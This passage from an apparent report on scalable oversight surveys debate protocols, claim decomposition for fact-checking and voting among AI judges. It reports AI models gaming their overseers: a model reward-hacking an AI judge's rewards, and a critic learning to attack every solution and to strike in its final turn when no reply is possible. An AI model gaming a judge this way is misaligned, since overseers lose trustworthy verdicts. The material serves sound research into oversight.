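An argument is *ρ-stable* if small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. (This ρ is unrelated to the earlier ones.) Suppose 60 of the official's 90 studies favor the new treatment, and the conclusion is that most studies do. If 15 of the 60, chosen at random, are wrong, there is no longer a majority. Each favorable study then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. It would also be 4 with 9,000 studies in the same proportions.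 A chain of 60 steps that all have to hold is much more fragile. If one step, chosen at random, is false, each step has only a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 60.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs before the rewards become informative. With *q* subclaims per round and *d* levels, recursive debate with random choices needs about *q*ᵈ debates, while prover-estimator debate needs about ρᵈ. With ten subclaims, five levels and a ρ of 2, that is 32 debates instead of 100,000. For a chain, ρ equals the number of steps, so both methods need the same number of debates.

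If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They also argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. This distrust is reasonable for a body of noisy studies but less so for mathematics, where every step of a valid proof must hold. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest using proofs that a computer can check.

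The number of subclaims per round also has to stay small, because the theorem's limit on the estimator's size contains the factor *q* · 2^(3*q*), which is 128 for two subclaims, about 160,000 for five and over 10 billion for ten. A July 2026 revision changed the 2025 definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem. Stability is now based on the probability of each subclaim by itself.

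In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol did not solve the examples that had first revealed the problem. Barnes also read the original definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate. The revised definition admits such arguments but offers no saving for a chain, so the objection still has force.

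Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with similar abilities, such as two copies of one model. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

### Training experiments with debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play prover and estimator in debates about long passages. A stronger model stood in for the human evaluator. The models learned almost nothing. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the provers' average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it was given the passage.

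Guan and Hou conclude that even if a game rewards honesty in theory, ordinary training may not be able to reach that outcome. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the models struggled with reading and decomposition before strategy could matter. The experiment also used shallow trees and no deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation. AISI has called for a trial with human participants, who could at least carry out the steps competently.

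Simpler forms of debate have done better with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using rewards from an AI judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models debated, accuracy and rewards could rise together. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues to the judge without an opponent. On code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only if the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability.

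Another team reported in July 2026 that debate training can improve answers while making verdicts worse. One model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, a second criticized it, and a weaker model judged. The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose, and it rose more than when the proposer argued alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve of the solution first and attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

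A developer who only wants a better proposer might accept this, but it would not help the official, who has to accept or reject one report. The critic also attacked the whole solution, so the experiment does not show whether narrowing the dispute to one small question would have helped the judge resist.

### Letting a debater overturn some of the evaluator's answers

Even a perfect debate ends with a question that the evaluator may answer incorrectly. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, a prover can choose subclaims that lead to a claim of that kind. Irving calls this a big issue and has sketched a protocol for an evaluator who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones.

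Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a classifier *R*, a rule that marks some questions with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the evaluator, Bob can replace the answer with any other. The only limit is that *R* may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions from the distribution μ:

Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

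With an ε of 1%, Bob could overturn the answers to 100 of 10,000 equally likely questions, and would choose the 100 that hurt Alice most. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement survives the loss of any such set of answers. She loses if she is defending a true statement that depends on a single answer, even if the evaluator would have answered that question correctly.

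One unsolved problem is how Bob can state the rule, which has to cover every possible question and so is far too large to write down. Irving borrows a technique from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob at the start, nicknamed Cliff, and asks it whether to overturn a particular question, resetting it each time so that it cannot adapt to the debate. Asking Cliff about questions drawn from μ shows whether Cliff overturns too many.

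But Cliff must then decide in advance how to answer questions that may come up only much later. Irving would like to build up these decisions as the debate proceeds but does not yet know how. The same questions can come up in different branches, so giving each branch its own share of the allowance isn't enough. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee remains once the debaters have limited computing power.

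Wei Dai raised a more basic difficulty with an example in which the evaluator can say whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overturn every one of them. In the official's case, questions about this town's pipes are surely less than 1% of everything people might ask an official, so Bob could overturn them all and prevent Alice from proving anything about the pipes.

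Counting only the questions in a single debate would prevent this, but an ε of 1% would then allow no errors in a debate with five questions. A distribution of questions about water treatment in many towns might be a workable compromise, but Bob could still concentrate the allowed errors on one town.

### An opposing advocate for each criterion

A developer can use an opponent without building a tree, by having the opponent argue against each item on a checklist. Akinwande and colleagues tried this in their study of dividing verdicts, using legal documents that lawyers had already graded. Claude Opus 4.8, as a single judge with no one trying to persuade it, wrongly accepted 33% of the criteria that the lawyers had marked as unmet. It wrongly accepted 51% when it also received a one-sided argument in favor of the document.

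Dividing the verdicts among several calls lowered the wrongful acceptance rate only to 40%. A one-sided case leaves out the counterevidence, however carefully a judge examines each criterion. Adding three skeptical reviewers without an opposing argument left the rate at 37%. Akinwande and colleagues then added an advocate who argued that each criterion was unmet, and an adjudicator who compared both arguments with the evidence. The rate fell to 16%, below the 26% for divided verdicts with no one-sided case.

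The advocate also led the judge to reject good work. In a separate, harder test with five rounds of persuasion, the judge wrongly rejected between 24% and 31% of the criteria that the documents met. It accepted 39% of unmet criteria in at least one round with the advocate, and 55% with divided verdicts alone. Adding a step in which the opposing sides reconciled their disagreements reduced wrongful rejections but raised wrongful acceptance to 58%.

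If the official's report met 40 of the 60 criteria and failed 20, these rates would mean about 3 wrongful acceptances with the advocate (at 16%), instead of 8 with divided verdicts alone. There would also be 10 to 12 wrongful rejections if the advocate's effect on them in the harder test applied here too. The legal results come from only one dataset, and on those documents the advocate did not improve accuracy when nobody was trying to persuade the judge. The official could therefore reserve the advocate for questions where wrongly accepting the assistant's claim would be much worse than wrongly rejecting it, such as whether the new treatment is safe to drink.

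## Finding what a piece loses when it is cut from its context

A debate may end with the official judging one sentence from page 21, and the judges in Ought's experiment saw only a few hundred characters. Judges who see so little have to assume that the words mean the same alone as in the document. When that assumption is wrong, they usually can't tell, because they can't see the surrounding text.

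### Four kinds of loss

A piece has a *missing referent* if it points to something that only the rest of the document identifies. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882," which was split from a sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium. Nobody can check that claim without knowing which bacterium it refers to.

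A *qualification left behind* makes the piece broader than the original statement. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" may be correct in a text about the United States, but it is wrong in most other countries. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses this sentence to show that a piece sometimes needs extra words to keep its meaning.

A *lost relation* is a connection between parts, such as order, cause or contrast, that none of the pieces contains. Hu and colleagues give the example of a claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID drug. Splitting it produced three claims: that other countries had proved something, that the regulator had withdrawn its approval, and that hydroxychloroquine had once counted as a COVID drug. A judge could accept all three without considering whether the regulator was wrong.

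An *effect spread over the whole* is something that many sentences convey only together. Ought found an example in a film review, in a paragraph about Ruth, a decent woman who meets an old racist at work, a jerk in a pickup truck and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but no single sentence shows much about whether the reviewer liked the film.

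These are roughly in order of how hard they are to repair. You can fix "the bacterium" by putting in its name, but no short phrase can replace the paragraph about Ruth.

### How a judge can be confident and wrong

One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations from a review of the film, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these will probably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is fairly clear from the rest of the review, where the reviewer mentions, for instance, that one of them has graduated from college.

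Ought saw the same pattern in many claims. With *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotation and *t* for the full text, it looks like this:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favor, and 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. To move a reader from 0.6 to 0.1, the rest of the review must be at least 13.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (3/2 divided by 1/9). So the judge may have reasoned well from the quotation and still be wrong, because the quotation left out strong evidence.

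A good record on ordinary quotations wouldn't protect the judge, because an expert defending a false claim can look for words that suggest something different out of context. An AI system that has read the official's ninety studies can do the same.

Allowing a longer piece helps in only some of these cases. Ought found that raising its rebuttal limit from 200 characters to about 300 would sometimes have been enough to correct the impression. In other cases, the relevant context was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

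### Checking a text one fact at a time

Automated fact-checking has used splitting on a much larger scale. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the accuracy of biographies written by language models. One model splits each sentence into *atomic claims*, each meant to state one fact. Another checks every claim against Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage of claims it finds supported. Checking claims separately shows which part of a sentence is wrong and gives credit for the rest.

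The score also depends on the splitting method. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several methods to the same biographies, which twelve models had written about 500 people. All but one method gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though the finest of these produced more than twice as many claims per biography as the coarsest. The exception, which gave an average of 24.1%, built claims from a grammatical analysis and turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". It also ranked GPT-4 third among the models, while every other method ranked it first.

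A splitter can also hide errors by leaving them out. Wanner and colleagues give the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the sentence gets a perfect score. They recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, which removes invented material but can't restore what the splitter left out.

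Hu and colleagues found a stranger case, in which the input credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter returned four claims that the two men had *not* founded them. All four claims are true, so a checker would have approved the false input.

### When splitting helps a checker

Hu and colleagues then tested whether splitting a text improves verdicts on the whole text. They compared three splitting methods, including FActScore's, with checking the text undivided. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

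| Texts | Checker | Undivided | Split, worst to best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |
| Bing Chat answers | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 49.6–55.9% |

They conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The losses are clearer than the gains. On the Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck lost between 3 and 9 points, while AlignScore gained at most 2 and stayed close to chance. The worst results on the chatbot answers came from FActScore's method, which cut Bing Chat's answers into an average of 58 claims each. GPT-4o-mini then accepted only 17% of the sound answers, compared with 84% when it read them whole.

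Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let *A*(whole) be the checker's accuracy on an undivided text and *A*(piece) its accuracy on the simpler pieces. Searching for evidence introduces errors at a rate *e* for one search and *E*ᵣ for many, and splitting introduces errors at a rate *E*_d. The two accuracies are then

undivided: *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

split: *A*(piece) × (1 − *E*_d) × (1 − *E*ᵣ)

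Suppose *e* and *E*_d are 5% and *E*ᵣ is 10%. With splitting, a weak checker that is right about 70% of whole texts and 90% of pieces improves from 67% to 77%, while a strong checker that is right about 88% of whole texts and 92% of pieces drops from 84% to 79%. Both suffer the same errors from splitting and searching, but the strong checker has less to gain from judging pieces. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error rates separately, so they consider the formula a plausible explanation but haven't tested it.

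A further experiment supports it. They assembled 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and split each into a set number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims and fell back to 0.62 with nine. They advise making fewer claims than the text has sentences, a much coarser split than FActScore uses.

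*MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims into two to four facts multiplied the cost by two to four but made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

Splitters have probably improved since then. For *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected 120 split passages by hand. Eleven had problems, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits, and none had lost any content. Correcting those eleven changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. But the inspectors compared the claims only with the passage they came from, so they would have missed a qualification twelve pages away.

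### Texts in which every fact is true

Even a perfect splitter would miss a text that misleads by how it selects or arranges true facts. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant. By this definition, a message can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

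In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test of this from 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts, each with a correct summary. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary with the events in that order. In one example, Mike is violent, and Amy leaves him and later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that Amy seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event still happened. Two annotators checked 200 of the false summaries and found that nearly all had changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

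Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored a correct summary above a false one, where chance is 50%. GPT-4o-mini did so 64.2% of the time when it compared the whole summary with the source, and 50.5% of the time with FActScore's method, which splits the summary into separate claims. Splitting therefore removed everything the model could detect. Even 64.2% is a poor result, and a current model would presumably do better with the whole text. But a better model wouldn't fix FActScore's method, because the false order isn't in any of the claims it checks.

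Newer benchmarks focus on omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) collects news previews, each with a picture and a short text, that can mislead readers about the full story. It includes only previews that people can't interpret properly without answers to questions such as why the event happened. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) contains passages from company filings, which annotators compared with evidence from corrected accounts and fraud enforcement cases. A company might attribute its growth to customer demand and omit that it recorded sales too early. The demand may be real, so a judge checking only the claim about demand will probably approve it.

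It also matters which facts are missing. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines how facts disappear when several AI agents discuss a news article. The agents can keep many facts and still give a misleading account if they drop caveats, conditions or counterevidence.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Isolation also keeps out material that might bias the judge, a benefit these experiments don't measure. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They wanted a model's written reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Otherwise, people who check the reasoning learn little about the answer.

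One study compared three ways for a model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote out its thoughts and then answered. In the second method, it wrote subquestions and answered them in the same context. In *factored decomposition*, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that didn't include the original question, then used those answers to choose a final one. For example, to decide whether one band formed before another, it asked separately when each had formed.

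| | Step by step | Subquestions, same context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

If a mistake in the reasoning changes the final answer, the model was probably using that reasoning. By this measure, subquestions made the model use its reasoning a good deal more, even when they were answered in the same context. Getting the model to resist the user's suggestion required separate contexts, because a prompt containing only "When was the band formed?" doesn't indicate which answer the user favors.

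Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from separating the contexts, since writing subquestions in one context lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But when the user suggested a wrong answer, separation would have been about 73% accurate, compared with 65% for ordinary reasoning. Separating the contexts could therefore be worth the usual loss of accuracy for an AI judge that reads material written to persuade it.

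The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context, got no useful answer, and asked the same question again instead of fixing it. The measures of faithfulness are also indirect, and the experiment used only one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

Stronger reasoning seems to have made splitting claims less useful for accuracy. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting numerical claims improved a fact-checking system's F1 by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports the opposite for such claims when a model reasons through a claim several times and a selection step picks the best attempt. The attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, and some subquestions led the model to side issues.

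Splitting can still help when each part comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that, on one dataset, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when each subclaim had matching evidence, but hardly changed it when every subclaim came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding subclaims without matching evidence lowered F1 by about 0.07. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether separate contexts would still make a current model's reasoning more faithful.

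### Rewriting a claim to stand alone

A piece with a missing referent can be rewritten to make sense by itself, which researchers call *decontextualization*. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, show how this can go wrong. A text describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema, and the splitter produces "He was a director." A rewriting step turns this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director," which makes a true claim false by adding the wrong date. A judge who rejects the new claim may be objecting to the date, the influence or the profession, and splitting was supposed to remove that ambiguity.

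Their solution is to show the judge both versions and ask only about the short one. They also tried giving the judge the original sentence as context, which raised the share of the same short claims it accepted from 33.0% to 41.5%. The context therefore changed the judge's verdicts, but the experiment had no correct answers to compare them with, so it doesn't show which set of verdicts was better.

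Gunjal and Durrett try to add as little as possible to each claim. Their *molecular facts* have to identify the people and events involved, and should use details that many sources mention. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough. Adding a date of birth would identify her more precisely, but few articles about Jansson would confirm it. A model first checks whether the subject could be confused with somebody else and what kind of detail would distinguish them, then rewrites the claim.

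They tested this on 726 claims about people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims and 74.7% for molecular ones. Atomic claims averaged 7.6 words and molecular ones 15. A simpler rewriting method did slightly better, at 76.2%, but in a small sample it added unnecessary material more than twice as often. No method solved the problem. The checker identified only 22% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported when they were in atomic form, and 39% when they were in molecular form.

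Extra details can also cause a checker to reject a sound claim. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported the core of a rewritten claim but omitted one of the added details. For example, an article might confirm that an album came out in 2018 without mentioning that it was a compilation. Depending on the rewriting method, the checker rejected between 1.7% and 9.6% of all rewritten claims because of an unnecessary detail.

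### Keeping dependent claims together

Rewriting a piece restores a relation only if the new version contains both sides of it. Hu and colleagues give an example in which French authorities cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118, supposedly because Imran Khan had criticized President Macron. The first split kept the two actions but dropped the cause. The revised split included the cause in each claim, so one claim is that the authorities cancelled the visas *because of* the criticism.

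They had GPT-4o look for errors like this and revise the split. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for undivided answers. Most of this gain recovered accuracy that the original split had lost.

The revised claim about the visas is nearly as long as the original sentence. A judge who finds plenty of evidence that the visas were cancelled may accept the whole claim without checking the cause. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives this as a reason to split claims, since support for two parts of a claim can obscure evidence against the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a model making this mistake, accepting complex claims on partial evidence.

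Zheng and colleagues keep the claims small and add a separate judgment about their order. Their method, DoveScore, divides a summary into events and descriptions and checks each one. It then compares the order of the confirmed events in the summary with their order in the source. If α is the share of claims that are events, the score is

α × (share of events confirmed) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions confirmed)

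The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all true, and 7 of the 28 event pairs are reversed. The order score is 0.75, so the total is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, whereas FActScore would give this summary a 1.

DoveScore separated correct from false summaries 65.3% of the time, far better than FActScore's 50.5% but only one point better than the same model reading the whole summary. It did slightly worse than reading the whole summary when the events had been reordered most subtly. Judging the order is also no longer a small task, because the model has to consider all the events together.

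The official would face the same problem with every repair:

| Loss | Piece as cut | Repaired piece | Added work for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent | "It is affordable." | "The new water treatment is affordable." | Find evidence about this treatment |
| Qualification | "A study found modest costs." | "A study of towns with modern pipes found modest costs." | Check the pipes as well as the costs |
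| Relation | The cost estimate on page 9 | The estimate together with the remark about old pipes on page 21 | Decide whether old pipes make the estimate unreliable |
| Effect of the whole | One reassuring sentence about safety | The whole discussion of safety | Read it all and weigh it |

The first repair takes little effort and is nearly always worth making. The last one undoes the cut. For the two in between, somebody has to know what is missing before they can add it, which usually means reading the document. The splitter has to get this right, because a later check may be unable to fix a mistake. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a final checking step could keep, downgrade or rescue the parts of a claim that the system had extracted, but it couldn't add a part that the system hadn't selected.

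### Counting the verdicts that context changes

A developer can measure how much context matters by giving the same pieces to judges with and without the full text:

1. Take a random sample of pieces from the log.
2. Give each piece to two judges who see nothing else, and to a third who also has the full text. Ask all three the same question.
3. Count how often the third judge disagrees with the first, and how often the first two disagree with each other.
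4. When a judge with the full text reaches a different verdict, ask which passages were responsible.

The judges should be different people, because nobody can forget a document they have read. With an AI judge, three separate calls to the same model are enough. The second judge is needed because some verdicts change for no particular reason, as they did when Lee and colleagues' models reread the same filings.

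Suppose the sample has 300 pieces. The two judges without the text disagree on 24 of them (8%), and the judge with the text disagrees with the first judge on 54 (18%). The difference suggests that context changes roughly 10% of verdicts. The developer should also count changes from "accept" to "reject" separately from changes the other way.

This test needs no experts, so it can cover many more pieces than the audit described earlier. However, it doesn't show which verdict is right, and a low count could mean either that the pieces stand on their own or that the judges with the full text didn't read it properly. To check, the developer can plant some pieces whose context is known to reverse the answer, like the quotations about "kids" and "brats". If judges with the full text still accept those, the low count is little evidence that the other pieces stand on their own.

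The developer can choose a repair by checking where the passages that judges named in the last step appear. If most are in the same paragraph as the piece, the developer can send judges the whole paragraph. If they are scattered through the document, as in some of Ought's reviews, a slightly longer piece won't help, and that kind of question should go to someone who reads the whole document.

The test as described would still miss the official's problem with the pipes, because the cost estimate on page 9 remains an accurate report of the study even after someone has read page 21. It would also miss the false summary about Amy, Mike and John, because every event in it happened. To catch these cases, the judges with the full text need a second question, and *The Deliberative Illusion* includes a suitable one. It gives a model all the facts from an article along with a subset of them, and asks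 whether the subset would give readers a significantly wrong understanding. For the pipes, the question could be whether someone who read only page 9 would misjudge the cost for this town, and a judge with the whole report should answer yes.

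## Combining separate verdicts into one judgment

Once the judges have given verdicts on the pieces, someone has to combine them into one verdict on the whole. The official may have sixty checklist answers, several opinions on some of them, and a few probabilities. Even if most of these are correct, a bad rule for combining them can reject nearly every sound report or approve a dangerous one.

### Requiring every step to pass

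If each step of an argument depends on the one before, a single bad step ruins the conclusion. The natural rule is to accept the argument only if every step passes. Suppose that a judge is right about 98% of steps and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of twenty correct verdicts is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so about a third of twenty-step arguments get at least one wrong verdict.

The rule is especially prone to rejecting sound arguments. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, all twenty steps of a sound argument will pass with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the rule rejects 64% of sound arguments. To bring that down to 5%, the judge could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 390.

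Getting a second opinion on each rejected step is easier than finding such a judge. If a second judge with the same error rates must confirm every rejection, and the two judges err independently, false alarms fall to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% per step. The rule then rejects about 5% of sound arguments. But requiring confirmation also lets more faults through, because if each judge notices a faulty step 80% of the time, both notice it only 64% of the time.

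If mistakes aren't independent, the chance that all twenty verdicts are right could be anywhere from 60%, if no two mistakes ever fall in the same argument, to 98%, if they all fall in the same few arguments. Clustered mistakes therefore make a chain of verdicts more reliable, although they hurt a vote among several judges.

The research group EleutherAI saw errors accumulate in an early test of factored cognition on GPT-3, a 2020 model. The model had to evaluate nested expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), either by answering directly or by rewriting the expression after each operation.

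| Depth of nesting | Correct, answering at once | Correct, step by step | Steps with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% | 59% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 80% |

The model was four to eleven times as accurate when it worked in steps, even though every step had to be right. Accuracy still fell steeply with depth, and EleutherAI suspected that the steps had become too hard for the model as well as more numerous. On word problems, where GPT-3 had to work out which calculations to do, worked examples barely helped. It scored at most 22.5%, compared with 20% for guessing.

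### Voting on each step

A vote can correct random mistakes before they accumulate. Three independent judges who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority with a probability of

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

or about 97%. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are.

The system that solved the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* voted on each of 1,048,575 moves. It asked the same model for a move again and again until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

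1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, it has practically no chance of finishing without voting. A lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three, which the system used, gives it 99.9%. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes.

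When *p* is below one half, the formula gives a lower chance of the right answer as the required lead grows. If a judge model gets a question about chlorine wrong 70% of the time, waiting for a lead of three votes leaves only a 7% chance of the right answer.

The puzzle suited voting. Every prompt contained the overall strategy, so the model only had to apply it to the current position. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never made a mistake on the same move. Even so, one move in the full solution took eighteen rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of repairing them, because they were a sign that the model had become confused, and confused answers tended to be wrong on the same moves. The way to split the problem was fixed in advance for the puzzle, but in preliminary work on multiplying large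 numbers, agents voted on that too.

Repeated votes from one model help much less on ordinary judging tasks. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. A model asked the same question several times usually repeated its mistakes. Taking the majority of three votes from the same model made almost no difference.

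### Judges who share their mistakes

Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of questions, including 8% that all three get wrong, and err independently on the rest. The majority is then right about 92% of the time, instead of the 97% it would reach if all their errors were independent. Adding more judges that get the same 8% wrong cannot raise it above 92%.

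Real models share mistakes to a similar degree. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models with accuracies of about 82% would have reached 91% by majority vote if their errors were independent, but they fell short. They often failed on the same questions because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

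Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Their ten judges, built from five small open models, had a correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones (the limit is 1/0.21, or about 4.8). The formula measures how much a developer can learn about average error from the votes, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

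More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that, among the strongest models, using judges from different developers hardly helped.

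Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models made the panel's errors more varied and doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote scored 91.5%, less than the three strongest models by themselves. On a second dataset, where the strong models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Developers should therefore test a panel's verdicts on examples with trusted answers rather than choosing it for its diversity alone.

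Li and Hai also calculate how far a majority vote can go. In their model, each judge's verdict depends on a hidden score, and any two judges' scores have a correlation of *c*. As the number of judges grows, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*c*),

where *p* is one judge's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Open models from different families had an average *c* of about 0.6. With *p* = 0.9, the limit is about 4.9%, so an infinite panel of such judges would still make more mistakes than three independent ones, who err 2.8% of the time.

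### How many judges must approve

A simple majority is also not always the right threshold. Suppose that five independent judges each approve 90% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones:

| Rule | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 59% | 0.03% |
| At least three must approve | 99% | 6% |
| One approval is enough | Over 99.9% | 67% |

The official might accept the drawback of the first rule for a claim that the water is safe to drink, but the last rule would be enough for a claim about the color of the new tanks.

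The extreme rules offer less protection when judges make the same mistakes. Even unanimous approval can be weak evidence of quality if judges' verdicts are more strongly correlated on bad claims than on good ones, because a bad claim that fools one judge is then likely to fool the others.

Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half their items and used them to choose a threshold for the other half. They tried several relative penalties for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. Simple majority had a penalty of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold from the relative penalties and each judge's error rates, as if errors were independent, reduced this to 52.50, and accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the threshold to the relative penalties and error rates. The official would have to decide which mistake is worse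 and estimate the error rates from an audit.

### Adding or multiplying scores

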